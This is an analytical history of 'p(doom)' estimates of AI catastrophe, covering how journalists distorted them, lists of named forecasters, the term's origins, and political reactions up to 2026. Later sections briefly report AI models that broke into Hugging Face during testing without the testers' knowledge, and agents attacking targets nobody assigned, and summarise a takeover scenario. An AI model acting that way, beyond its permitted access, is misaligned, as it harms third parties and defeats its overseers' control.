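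Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which made Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" look like an estimate of that. Three months earlier, Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had treated his older range of 10 to 25% the same way. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted "badly" to include threats to "societal systems" and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. Windows Central presented the number both as a warning about job losses and as the chance of "AI dooming us all".

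A year later, when the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard of AI-made forecasts, it wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to the Axios article, in which Amodei mentions neither extinction nor a time frame.

The institute then contrasted the 25% with its expert panel's median estimate of a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Nobody can calculate the real difference between Amodei's view and the experts' from these figures, because a future that goes "really, really badly" might include disasters with few deaths or none. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Amodei is more than twelve times as worried as the experts, and about a far worse event, as a literal reading would suggest.

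### Hubinger's ten years

Evan Hubinger's estimate was more specific and in writing, but reporters still changed almost every part of it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the key sentence: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, shortened Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10% in the headline and added a condition in the summary, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's sentence. If he had meant 10% without safeguards, and thought there was an even chance of getting safeguards that worked perfectly, his overall estimate would have been 5%.

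The summary above the Los Angeles Times article credits the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", in the plural. Hubinger had said "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when giving the number. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* explains this distinction properly and adds that Anthropic had not officially given any such probability.

The Irish Times moved Hubinger's deadline to 2030, "by the time the next Fifa World Cup rolls around", and attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower". Hubinger was still working at Anthropic, so the whistleblower was presumably Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation he was responding to. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", so the newspaper may have combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's probability. The change matters because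 a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4% by the summer of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he didn't give a figure for 2030.

L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, kept the ten years but credited the whole estimate to Coxon. This could affect how much weight readers give the estimate, because some will trust a person who gave up a job over the danger, while others will prefer the person who leads the company's research on preventing it.

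### Lists of named people

Many P(doom) estimates end up in public lists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* draws on two of these lists, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the campaign group PauseAI. In November 2026 the Wikipedia list had 39 entries. Most were for AI researchers and company founders, but the list also included two technology journalists, a live streamer, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission and a software developer known only as "15".

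People get on the list by stating a number in public, often because an interviewer asked for one. Several entries come from *Doom Debates*, a show devoted to the subject. People who find the question meaningless and decline to answer don't appear. Thirteen of the 39 people are listed at 50% or higher, while only one in ten respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%. The list's average would therefore be a poor measure of AI researchers' opinions.

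The dates can also be misleading. Shane Legg's "5–50%" is dated May 2025, when an editor looked up the page, but Legg gave that answer in 2011.

All the figures appear in one column, though they measure different things. Hubinger's is the probability of extinction within ten years. The 50% listed for Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are both listed as "above 0%", which excludes only a probability of zero. Footnotes explain some of these differences, but people who copy the column tend to omit the footnotes.

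Holden Karnofsky's entry of 10 to 90% comes from a discussion of what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which opinions he considers overconfident. The appendix of *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 50%, the midpoint of the range. It also says that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but omits the median of 5% and the fact that the question also covered disempowerment. It does warn that the estimates it lists use different definitions and often lack a deadline.

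Even a very confident person's number can vary between sources. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) is 99% in Field, 99.9% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and 99.99% in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Across these figures, the implied chance of avoiding doom falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Growiec and Prettner fitted a model to other people's estimates, and doing the same with Yampolskiy's could give very different results depending on the source used.

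The lists are better evidence of how widely informed people disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same line of research, and their entries are 10 to 20%, 20% and less than 0.01%. As with Tegmark and Ball, the gap is too wide for different definitions to explain. A list with accurate dates can also show how people change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20% to more than 80% in two years.

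The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The estimates differ so widely that many of the people listed must be badly wrong, but the spread doesn't show which ones. It is therefore no more a reason to assume the risk is tiny than to assume it is large.

### Reporting an estimate well

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people, journalists included, assume a number from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting such events. A good report should therefore make clear that the figure is a personal judgment and give the event, the deadline, any condition, the date of the statement, and any qualifier such as "more than". All of this fits in one sentence: in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment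 science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

For a survey, readers also need to know who was invited, how many replied, how many answered each question, and how widely the answers varied. In 2023, ESPAI's organizers contacted about 18,500 researchers who had published AI papers, and 15% took part. Of the 655 who were asked about the next 100 years, half gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 41% gave at least 10%. The mean answer was 14.4%.

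When a speaker doesn't specify the outcome or time frame for an estimate, anyone reporting it should mention that. Dario Amodei, asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but did not explain what that would include or when it might happen.

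## From an online forum to scientists and company heads, 2009 to 2025

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" came from a skeptic and was not about AI in particular. In May 2009 a programmer named Tim Tyler asked in a comment on LessWrong why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky had launched the discussion site that year for people who wanted to reason more accurately. Tyler suggested that some of those who overestimated p(doom) wanted attention, and wrote that "doom sells." The astronomer Martin Rees had put a probability of 0.5 near the front of *Our Final Century*, and people took notice.

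Tyler's main evidence was thousands of years of failed predictions that the world would end. One reader replied that the world's survival so far is no evidence, presumably because nobody could observe a world that had ended. Another said that there were now plausible ways for the world to end. People still use all three arguments in debates about AI.

### A community that asked for numbers

Tyler did not explain the notation, and LessWrong readers did not need an explanation. Members thought people should state their degree of belief as a number and revise it as evidence arrives. The site's reader surveys had questions on P(God), P(Aliens), P(Cryonics) and other probabilities.

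People who state a belief as a probability can calculate how far to revise it, because each piece of evidence multiplies their odds. A probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so forum members regarded it as a mistake. When the AI developer Monica Anderson gave a 0.00% chance that human-level AI would quickly make itself vastly superhuman, one reader objected that they wouldn't go that low even for the claim that God created the universe 6,000 years ago.

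Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, had a practical reason to adopt the habit. They compare causes by expected benefit, which for preventing a disaster depends on how likely the disaster is.

### Early estimates and a skeptical field

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe predates the term "P(doom)". In July 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median answers.

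| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI was the only cause for which participants gave the same median probability to a billion deaths and to extinction. They apparently thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. They rated weapons made with molecular nanotechnology as likely as AI to cause extinction, though few people rank the two dangers together today. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and everyone who answered had chosen to attend a four-day conference on catastrophes.

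In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, began emailing AI researchers to learn what they thought of the risk from AI and to make them more aware of it. Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, replied with an estimate of 5 to 50% for extinction soon after human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered AI the biggest risk of the century, ahead of engineered pathogens, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off an arms race.

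Most of the 37 experts in the series found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Peter Gacs said near 1%, and Pei Wang thought it made little sense to talk about probability here. Kevin Korb complained that the question had no deadline, since the probability that humans eventually go extinct is 1. Kruel then added "within 100 years". Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some around.

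Doubts about technical progress don't explain these answers. Among the 20 people who gave a full set of dates, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2035. Many of them worked on AGI, though, and other researchers were probably less optimistic.

Three months before Tyler's comment, the field's main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had brought together a panel of leading researchers at Asilomar in California to look into the matter. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe overall skepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and favored more research on checking how complex systems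 behave.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside the field and that the panelists found them alarmist. About five years afterward, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

Many people objected when Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates warned about AI. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that none of the three was an AI researcher. It quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought popular fears confused intelligence with autonomy. In 2016 Etzioni used his own survey of researchers to argue against *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We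 Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the book owed its influence much more to its argument for why superintelligence could be dangerous than to Bostrom's survey data, and that Etzioni had not addressed that argument.

Researchers' public dismissals do not match their survey answers very well. In the year of that exchange, respondents to the first ESPAI round gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Someone can sincerely call a 5% risk unlikely, though, and the Asilomar panel never put a number on "low likelihood".

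### One in ten

Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate of the period in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by "unaligned artificial intelligence" at 1 in 10, so AI accounted for roughly 60% of the total.

Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether even that range is too precise, since the true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than his 10% estimate but can't be a hundred times higher. The post also notes that Ord never says exactly what he means by unaligned AI.

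People who repeated the 1 in 6 figure often changed its meaning. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours interview published when the book came out, describes it as the chance of humanity "being extinguished this century", although an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) reports that the figure made headlines and that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh still cited it in a speech three years later.

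The group of researchers working on the problem remained small. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls AI safety "a nascent research community" without its own conference, and lists forecasting as one of the community's common features.

### What happened in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that it had a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that could pass a simulated bar exam.

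Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed, followed by tens of thousands of others. No major laboratory paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown in an article for TIME magazine.

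On May 1, 2023, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the newspaper that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this.

In a 22-word sentence published on May 30, the Center for AI Safety said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) also lists Bill Gates and the musician Grimes among the hundreds of signatories.

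Politicians picked up the phrase within months. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue*, 2026). A year later the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the groups writing its code of practice for AI companies.

The sentence contained no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as people who put it at 90%. Asking for someone's p(doom) was a quick way to learn their estimate. In July 2023, Australia's ABC News explained the term as a dark in-joke. Kevin Roose's New York Times article *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*, published on December 6, reported that the former joke had become part of ordinary conversation, according to a summary by Valuetainment. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom* (2023) explained the term a day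 later.

### Why the idea spread then

AI researchers in general had not become more pessimistic, as the ESPAI rounds show, although they did expect powerful AI much sooner.

The Oxford survey and Ord's book had each included a short, quotable number years earlier, so such a number doesn't explain the timing either. Neither does fame, since Hawking, Musk and Gates were as well known in 2015 as anyone who signed in 2023. The joint signature also had a precedent. In January 2015, thousands of people, including Hawking and many AI researchers, signed a Future of Life Institute letter about keeping AI safe and beneficial.

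By 2023, however, anyone with an internet connection could try the technology, and the people giving the warnings had helped to invent it. Researchers could not dismiss Hinton and Bengio as outsiders, the way they had dismissed Hawking. The models' progress also seems to be much of the reason such respected researchers were giving warnings, since Hinton changed his mind about timing after seeing what the models could do. Visible progress is therefore probably the most important cause of the public attention, though all of these events came within a few months and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

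The joint statement made it easier for individual scientists to speak, and showed reporters that competing companies agreed on something. Interviewers could ask anyone for their P(doom), which helped keep the subject in the news after the statement was no longer new.

### LeCun and Andreessen

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, became the best-known opponent of these fears among senior researchers. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over were "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals. He also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, and thinks language models are too limited to take over.

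Lists of estimates give LeCun's p(doom) as less than 0.01%, with the explanation that he considers doom less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. By that estimate, LeCun's comparison would put his p(doom) below about 0.0001%, a hundredth of the listed limit.

People who worry about AI reply that a system without an instinct for dominance could still seek power as a means to almost any goal, through instrumental convergence. Jet engines became safe because engineers could study the crashes. The same approach would work for AI only if the early failures were small and noticeable, and whether they would be is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

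Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, puts his p(doom) at zero. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is not alive and has no motives. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it can still beat its opponent. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes technology enthusiasts like Andreessen as far more worried about regulators overreacting and stopping a technology that could save the world than about the dangers of AI itself.

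Andreessen's essay also compares people who fear AI to members of an apocalyptic cult. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people on both sides. One speaker likened talk of doom to a new religion, and another attributed it to men's anxiety about status. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety. Neither psychological explanation for talk of doom shows that the risk is small, since people can hold a true belief for a bad reason.

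### Diversion and marketing

Other critics thought the extinction warnings did harm. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on an influential 2021 paper about language models responded to the pause letter within days. They wrote that the letter dwelt on imaginary future systems and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites many contributions to the quarrel, including *AI Doomerism is a Decoy*, an article The Atlantic ran in June 2023.

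The quarrel was partly between researchers in AI ethics and researchers in AI safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had assumed that the two terms meant more or less the same thing before he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other", a remark Häggström (2024) quotes at the start of *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*.

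Critics claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments testing this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which continued to concern them more. This is good evidence against diversion among ordinary readers. The critics could still be right about lawmakers, who have limited time, and funders, who have limited money. But it's doubtful that much of the money for work on catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to AI ethics, because many of the donors came from effective altruism, which, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) explains, treats preventing existential catastrophe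 as a long-term moral priority.

Critics also accuse the companies of using the warnings as marketing, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. They were still making this charge in June 2026, when Newport's *Dear AI Companies* called the practice "doom trolling". Some critics add that companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, and that October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture regulation. LeCun's employer was giving away its models and stood to lose from such rules.

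Marketing can't explain most of the early warnings. Legg gave his estimate when DeepMind had nothing to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak about the risks. Andreessen makes a better case in his essay that the warnings serve commercial interests. He argues that sincere campaigners and people who stand to profit end up asking for the same laws. On that view, a company head can believe a warning and still benefit from it.

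### Competition and new warnings in 2024 and 2025

In *The Precipice revisited*, a July 2024 lecture, Ord (2024) described growing public awareness of the dangers of AI and a shift in government policy toward regulation. The shift was short-lived in the United States. That September, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. In January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order removing barriers to AI development, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled expensive American ones. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that after Congress declined to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Trump tried to block such regulation by executive order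 in December.

Company heads kept answering the question. Besides Amodei's 25%, Benjamin Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, gave 0 to 10% in July 2025, and Musk's answers ranged from about 10 to 30%. Altman and Hassabis said only that the risk was above zero. The podcaster Lex Fridman first gave his own figure, 10%, when he raised the subject with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. By then the term was familiar enough for the rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard to name its new label p(doom) Records.

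These answers didn't slow anyone's spending on larger models. The arms race that Legg had feared in 2011 was under way, though openly, and the companies whose leaders gave the estimates were leading it.

The most prominent warnings of 2025 did not depend on a p(doom). In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research. In one ending the companies keep racing and the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down in time to regain control. Kokotajlo's own p(doom) was 70 to 80%, but the story presents the catastrophe as a series of decisions that readers can debate one at a time. Vice President JD Vance said in a May interview that he had read it.

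Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, and it became a bestseller. Its title is a conditional claim without a percentage.

In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included people who agree on little else, such as the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

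Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, did not sign this one. Calling extinction risk a priority had required no sacrifice from them, but a ban would have stopped their companies' most important work. Critics can reasonably see this as a sign that the companies' concern has limits. It is also consistent with the belief, expressed by several company heads, that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that careful people should build it first.

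### Networks, money and membership

The people who first worried about AI spent years building organizations before the public took an interest. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It identifies four activities that hold the group together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and then read the forums' research papers after work. Members have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas reach public debate by several routes.

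In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, published an estimate that if AGI was developed by 2070, there was a 15% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. The fund offered a prize of up to $1.5 million for an argument that moved this estimate below 3% or above 75%. A large funder was thus treating a subjective probability as an ordinary working assumption.

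This account explains much about the form of the public debate. By 2023 the community already had the vocabulary, the surveys, the arguments and two nonprofits able to collect signatures quickly. It explains the timing less well. The community had existed since the early 2000s, and its richest new donor collapsed in November 2022, just before public interest began to rise sharply. If money had been the main cause, attention should have fallen in 2023.

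Close networks can also make a belief look better supported than it is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by working outside it, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and many members may therefore hold an estimate mainly because someone they respect holds it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 proposal for a code of research practice, would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their work.

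Members do disagree with their leaders, however. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on one of the community's forums, argues that in the early 2000s nobody had good reason to be highly confident in a very sudden leap to superintelligence. It notes that later arguments for a slower transition persuaded some people, which would not happen if members only copied one another.

Money and loyalty influence the skeptics too. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* includes a complaint from journal issue editors that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish about the industry. That pressure could discourage warnings about a company's products as easily as encourage them.

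Another explanation is that people give a p(doom) to show that they belong to a group, which would make giving a number more important than its accuracy. At gatherings of AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, people have opened conversations by asking for each other's p(doom). *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalls in a footnote a joke that too low an answer could get a person barred from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls the number a "pseudo-scientific" way of expressing the strength of a belief.

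Membership probably explains why asking the question became a custom, and it may influence some answers. In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, people at Yudkowsky's institute gave much higher estimates than people who named other employers. They may have adopted their colleagues' numbers, or they may have chosen to work with people who already agreed with them.

Signaling is a poor explanation for what happened once the term left the community, because Hinton and Bengio had been famous for decades and did not need a forum's approval. Bengio did adopt some of its methods, though. On his website, he recommends estimating the chances of several better-defined events that could together lead to catastrophe, and offers other experts a poll so they can do the same.

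## How the estimates entered politics and general news in 2026

In early 2026, people who predicted an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, most of the attention over the previous two years had gone to how AI might help or harm the economy. Then, in late July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without the testers' knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such incidents about a week apart, and both paused some testing to add safeguards, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

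That month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter affected the public much less than one resignation did in September.

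### The resignation and the replies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he did not give a probability. He also wrote that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* also quotes his more hopeful remarks. He called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that had made agreements between American companies more feasible, though he thought preventing a global race might require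 a temporary ban on making models more capable.

In his reply, Evan Hubinger put the probability of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on course to manage it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his statement in full. Most headlines used the percentage and did not mention the lack of a plan, although Hubinger is far better placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan than to know the probability of extinction.

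Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons, neither of which depends on an estimate of the chance of extinction. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

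Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He therefore agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about what to do. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

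Sam Altman endorsed the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk backed it too, but in a weaker form. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Doing so would not address Amodei's first concern, which was AI that builds better AI inside the companies.

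### Why this warning spread

By September 13, X had counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post. Jan Leike's May 2024 post announcing his resignation from OpenAI, which also accused the company of neglecting safety, had about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post announcing his resignation from Anthropic had about 1 million. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026) treats a later count of 171 million views as the number of people reached, but one person can view a post several times. Even so, the roughly 28-fold difference between Coxon's and Leike's view counts needs an explanation.

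In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) attributes the post's spread to the replies. Senior colleagues had mostly kept quiet after earlier resignations, but this time Hubinger agreed in public, his colleague Samuel Marks called the account broadly accurate, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Readers could dismiss one departing employee more easily than the person in charge of the relevant research. Hubinger also replied early enough to have helped the post spread, since news sites were quoting him by the morning of September 9.

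Some accounts overstate how many of these people still worked at Anthropic. Both Lichtenberg and the blogger list Joe Benton among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, but he had left in late August for the testing organization METR, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. A more serious difficulty is that agreement among insiders can't be enough on its own, because insiders had agreed in public before. The heads of the three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, and over 1,100 employees signed the July letter.

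The Hugging Face incident better explains the timing, because it gave people a real example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) quotes a colleague who makes this argument and also points to worries about jobs and data centers. Leike and Sharma had no such example to point to, unlike the people who signed the July letter.

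Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers, which were not a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it. This would help explain why politicians responded so quickly, but it is less clear why anger about electricity bills would make someone share a post about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats anger about bills and concern about extinction as separate kinds of opposition to the same industry.

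Critics of Coxon suspect a campaign. He revised the posts several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share them. The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the first post appeared, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had 50,000 followers, shared it within ten minutes. Coxon told CNN he had hoped it would go "a bit viral". This preparation probably helped the post spread at first, but it can't account for most of the 169 million views. Many people with more followers and better press contacts have tried to spread the same message.

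Chance may explain much of the rest of Coxon's reach. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and then repeat it to others. A small early advantage can decide which of several similar posts spreads widely. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against what he wrote.

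The breach and the insiders' replies together fit the timing best, and a resignation by one named person is easier to retell than a letter about pacing. It is impossible to measure from a single case how much luck contributed. The presence of a probability explains little. Hinton had given 10 to 20% years earlier, and Coxon's post was already spreading when Hubinger added the figure that gave journalists a headline.

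### Sincerity and self-interest

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics again accused them of using their warnings as marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because investors paying for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A company in the lead loses less from a slowdown than its rivals do, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow.

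Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. Delaying a sale costs a company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a post on X, though a company might have other reasons to wait. Serazio's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, so Altman's sincerity wouldn't refute it. The argument also doesn't help determine whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

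### Congress, the White House and the courts

Politicians from both American parties reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said that even the people building AI concede it could endanger humanity's future. Coxon's post gave Sanders a larger audience, but he had already written to the heads of AI companies in August asking them to pause. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit developing superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules, the Los Angeles Times reported.

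On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Trump rejected the warnings at first. On September 14 he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also said the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and that slowing down would help China. Chinese officials dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

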